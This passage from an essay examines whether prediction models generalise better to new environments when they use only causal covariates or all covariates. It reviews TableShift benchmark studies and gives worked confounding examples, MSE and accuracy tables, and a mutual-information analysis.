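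These results are strong evidence against the popular advice to drop covariates that aren't causes to make a model more robust. They are weaker evidence about environments where the probabilities change a lot, partly because accuracy depends only on the yes-or-no answer. Suppose that 10% of households with certain characteristics receive food stamps in one region and 40% in another. The most accurate answer is "no" in both, so a model trained in the first region could still give the most accurate answer in the second even if its predicted probability was 30 percentage points too low, an error that would increase its MSE.

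Nastl and Hardt suggest a related explanation for their results. They write that if every environment is a positive reweighting of the others, the most accurate rule in one environment is also the most accurate in the rest. This is true if the weights depend only on the covariates (covariate shift). If the weights also depend on the outcome, they change the probability of a "yes" at given covariates and may move it across one half, which would change the most accurate prediction.

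### Choosing covariates does not remove confounding

Nastl and Hardt compared sets of covariates; they did not compare E[Y | X] with an estimate of f. They note that hidden variables may confound the relationship between their causal covariates and the outcome. If they do, a regression on the causal covariates alone is still a naive regression.

In the shop example, advertising causes sales, but the index of station passengers does not. An analyst advised to use only causal covariates would therefore drop the index and regress sales on the advertising budget, which gives the naive line 2X. Including the index gives 5X/3 + 2W/3. Both differ from the structural line, X. The table gives the MSE of all three after various changes.

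| Change from the training environment | Causal covariate only, 2X | All covariates, 5X/3 + 2W/3 | Structural line, X |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2.33 | 5 |
| Average demand rises by 2 | 7 | 4.11 | 21 |
| All budgets rise by 2 | 7 | 4.11 | 5 |
| Lottery sets budgets, with variance 2 | 7 | 4.11 | 5 |
| Confounder link reversed | 11 | 5.89 | 5 |
| Station index becomes much noisier | 3 | 5.89 | 5 |

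In every row except the last, the regression on all covariates predicts better than the regression on the causal covariate alone, and its MSE rises by less. A benchmark of environments like these would therefore reproduce Nastl and Hardt's main findings despite severe hidden confounding. It would not show whether the structural line was worth estimating, because neither regression estimates it.

None of the causal methods in Nastl and Hardt's comparison uses an instrument or residual moments to remove confounding bias. The theorems discussed earlier also concern the worst case over a set of environments, and the comparison has only one new environment per task, which isn't enough to measure a worst case. Nastl and Hardt say that their results do not contradict the theory. They question whether its assumptions are realistic for data like these, and argue that supporters of causal methods should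 now produce real datasets where the methods work. They mention two candidates from earlier research: predicting deaths from pneumonia among patients outside hospital, and predicting hospital deaths after a change of record-keeping system.

They also doubt that f is the same everywhere. They cite research in which smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but much less in California. If effects often vary like this, f differs between environments, and an instrument in the training environment can't correct for that.

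### Unstable causes and mild shifts

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that many of the covariates on the causal lists were not stable. They examined Nastl and Hardt's measurements of concept shift in three tasks where causal covariates had done especially badly. In the income task, place of birth and race were on the causal list but had large shifts. The same was true of age and difficulties with thinking or seeing in a task about public health insurance. Many non-causal covariates hardly shifted.

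Machlanski and colleagues conclude that Nastl and Hardt either misclassified the covariates or missed some confounders, but there are other possible explanations. The relationship between income and race alone can change because racial differences in education vary by region, even if all the causes of income work the same way everywhere. The effects themselves may also vary, as with class sizes. The three tasks are among those with the largest gaps, so the pattern may be weaker in the other 13.

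Even if the reply is right about these covariates, it offers little help to an analyst. Nastl and Hardt consulted the research literature and a medical practitioner, which is about as much as most analysts could do. If that is not enough to identify a stable set of causes, the advice to use only such causes is hard to follow. Machlanski and colleagues themselves conclude that causality cannot be reduced to a rule for selecting covariates.

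They add a simulation with the equation

y = ax + s(b · r) + noise

where x is the covariate they treat as causal, r is a list of other covariates, a and b are fixed, and s is 1 in training. With s = 1 in the new environment as well, a regression on all the covariates predicts best. With s = −1, the regression on x alone does better. If x and r are independent, the first regression's error contains (s − 1)(b · r) and the second's contains s(b · r), so they break even at s = 1/2. This is the same threshold as for the naive and structural lines, where more than half of the training bias had to carry over. The example shows that dropping an unstable covariate can help, though r appears in the equation for y and is therefore a cause whose effect changes, not a non-causal covariate.

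In 2024, Olawale Salaudeen, Nicole Chiou and Sanmi Koyejo raised a broader objection, which Machlanski and colleagues also discuss. A causal predictor can only outperform other predictors on a benchmark if the new environment breaks the correlations that those predictors use. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that many benchmarks contain no such shift. A simulation by Nastl and Hardt supports part of this argument, since the causal covariates gave the best predictions only after a strong shift.

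For example, suppose head office tests the naive and structural lines in twenty regions where budgets have risen or fallen by at most a thousand euros. The naive line predicts better in all twenty, with an MSE of at most 4, compared with 5 for the structural line. If budgets in the next region rise by three thousand euros, the naive line's MSE is 12 and the structural line's is still 5. Neither the original tests nor twenty more like them would reveal that the naive line does worse after a change this large.

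The objection is logically sound but easy to misuse. If researchers accept a benchmark as valid only when the causal predictor performs best, no benchmark can count against causal prediction. The environments in TableShift are real regions and groups of people, and a user whose new environment resembles them has good reason to use all the covariates. The objection matters to users who expect a larger or different change, such as a new policy that breaks the link between a covariate and the hidden confounder.

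### Shifts in hidden confounding as an explanation

Reddy and colleagues accept Nastl and Hardt's results and propose that they arise because the distribution of a hidden confounder shifts between environments. Under such a shift, no single prediction rule is best in every environment, which would explain why methods designed to find one do badly. Extra covariates help because they carry information about the confounder, even if they do not affect the outcome.

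Their simulation mentioned earlier, in which the trend within every environment reverses in the pooled data (Simpson's paradox), illustrates this. In one linear version of their model, with H for the hidden confounder, the equations are

X = 0.3H + noise

Y = X − 2H + noise

and the average of H is −2 or 2 in the training environments, and 0 or 4 in the new ones. Suppose that H and each noise term have variance 1 within an environment. The regression slope within each environment is then about 0.45, so Y rises with X. But the environment with the higher average of H has a higher average X and a much lower average Y, and the slope in the pooled data is about −1.07. The pooled line has an MSE of about 14.8 in training and 37.6 in the new environment where H averages 4. In their experiments, Reddy and colleagues found that invariant risk minimisation and two other methods designed for new environments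 also learned a downward slope.

They then gave the regression summary statistics of X in each environment. With the average of X as a second covariate, the best rule in this version is

0.45 × X − 6.12 × (average of X in the environment)

and its MSE is about 4.7 in every environment, old or new. The average of X works as a proxy for the average of H. An accurate proxy for H itself does better still, because it also captures differences within an environment.

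This supports Reddy and colleagues' claim that a model should learn how the relationship varies between environments, as long as the averages keep moving for the same reason. If a policy raised every X by 1 and left H alone, Y would rise by 1, but the rule would predict a fall of about 5.7. The slope of 0.45 also differs from the structural slope of 1. The summary statistics recover only the sign of the true relationship between X and Y, because H also varies within each environment, although Reddy and colleagues describe them as recovering the relationship itself.

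### What the information measures establish

Reddy and colleagues also offer a general theory based on mutual information. I(A; B) measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B, and I(A; B | C) is the average amount once C is known. Write Ŷ for the prediction, Φ for the summary of the covariates that the model uses, and G for the environment. Then

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(Φ; Y | G) + ½[I(Y; G) − I(Y; G | Φ)] + ½[I(Φ; G) − I(Φ; G | Y)] − I(Φ; Y | Ŷ)

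The first term measures how informative the model's summary is within environments. The first bracket contains the shift in the outcome minus the concept shift. The second bracket contains the shift in the summary minus the shift that remains among cases with the same outcome. The last term is the information in the summary that the prediction does not use.

The formula is correct and follows from the chain rule for mutual information. Since the model calculates Ŷ from Φ, the information the prediction carries about Y is I(Φ; Y) minus the part the model doesn't use. Bringing in the environment gives two ways to expand I(Φ; Y), and the formula is their average.

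Reddy and colleagues then argue that both brackets cancel when a hidden confounder affects X and Y and either X causes Y or Y causes X. The best strategy would then be to maximise the information within environments and waste none of it. The argument has a gap because both brackets equal the same quantity, I(Φ; Y) − I(Φ; Y | G). They claim that if X causes Y, the first bracket cannot be negative and the second cannot be positive. Both conditions can hold only if both brackets are zero, which nothing guarantees.

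The running example is a counterexample. Suppose average demand varies between regions, following a normal distribution with variance 1. The budget then carries about 0.94 bits of information about sales within a region, but about 1.22 bits in the pooled data, because there it also indicates what kind of region the shop is in. The brackets therefore do not vanish, even though demand affects both budgets and sales, and budgets affect sales.

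The estimates from real data are also doubtful. Reddy and colleagues estimated the shifts in eight TableShift tasks and reported a concept shift of about 2 in seven of them. For a yes-or-no outcome, this quantity can't exceed 1 bit, so the estimates must be wrong. Even accurate estimates would not show that hidden confounding caused the shifts. In their food stamp example, each state has its own eligibility rules, so the same household may qualify in one state and not in another. These rules would change how the outcome responds to the covariates even without a confounder. They also asked the language model GPT-4o to suggest hidden confounders for each dataset, which shows at most that some are plausible.

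### Accuracy by method and covariates

The accuracy figures do not depend on this theory. Reddy and colleagues used Nastl and Hardt's lists of covariates with tasks from TableShift: food stamps, hospital readmission, income, public health insurance, unemployment, diabetes, hypertension and ASSISTments. They compared XGBoost (a boosting model), an ordinary neural network and three methods designed for new environments, including Group DRO, which reduces the worst error among the training groups, and V-REx, which penalises differences in error between environments. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, first in the training environments and then in the new one.

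| Method | Causal covariates | Arguably causal | All covariates |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 81.2 / 69.9 | 84.8 / 76.7 | 85.2 / 77.0 |
| Neural network | 80.5 / 69.7 | 81.9 / 73.8 | 83.6 / 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 80.9 / 69.6 | 83.8 / 73.5 | 78.4 / 72.3 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 67.9 / 61.2 | 68.2 / 63.0 | 71.2 / 64.9 |
| V-REx | 54.4 / 56.6 | 62.3 / 63.5 | 59.7 / 63.1 |

With XGBoost, moving from the causal to the arguably causal covariates raised accuracy in the new environment by 6.8 percentage points, and adding all the others raised it by only 0.3 more. For the neural network, Group DRO and V-REx, adding the others slightly reduced accuracy. So most of the benefit comes from covariates that may well be causes, such as obesity in the diabetes task. The causal-only lists probably do badly in large part because they omit real causes. The results are much weaker evidence that clearly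 non-causal covariates improve predictions in new environments.

The poor results of the specialised methods also need careful interpretation, because the figures above are averages over five random choices of settings, which disadvantages methods that are sensitive to tuning. Reddy and colleagues therefore tuned three of the methods on five of the tasks. After tuning, average accuracy in the new environments was 80.9% for the neural network, 79.6% for Group DRO and 65.5% for invariant risk minimisation.

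Invariant risk minimisation was only 43% accurate at predicting diabetes in the new environment, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points between runs that differed only in their random starting point. On food stamps, income and unemployment, its accuracy was identical in every run, which suggests that it gave the same prediction for everyone. These training failures are a good reason not to use the method on such data, but they do not show how a truly invariant rule would perform.

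Abbavaram and colleagues (2026) argue that boosting succeeds under hidden confounding partly because it can infer stable environments within the data and predict well inside each one. Abbavaram Gowtham Reddy led both this work and the study by Reddy and colleagues, so it is not independent support for that study's explanation. The preprint *CausalShift* (2026) presents a framework for diagnosing the type of shift before choosing a method. It argues that some existing frameworks require a complete causal graph or several different training environments, which analysts rarely have.
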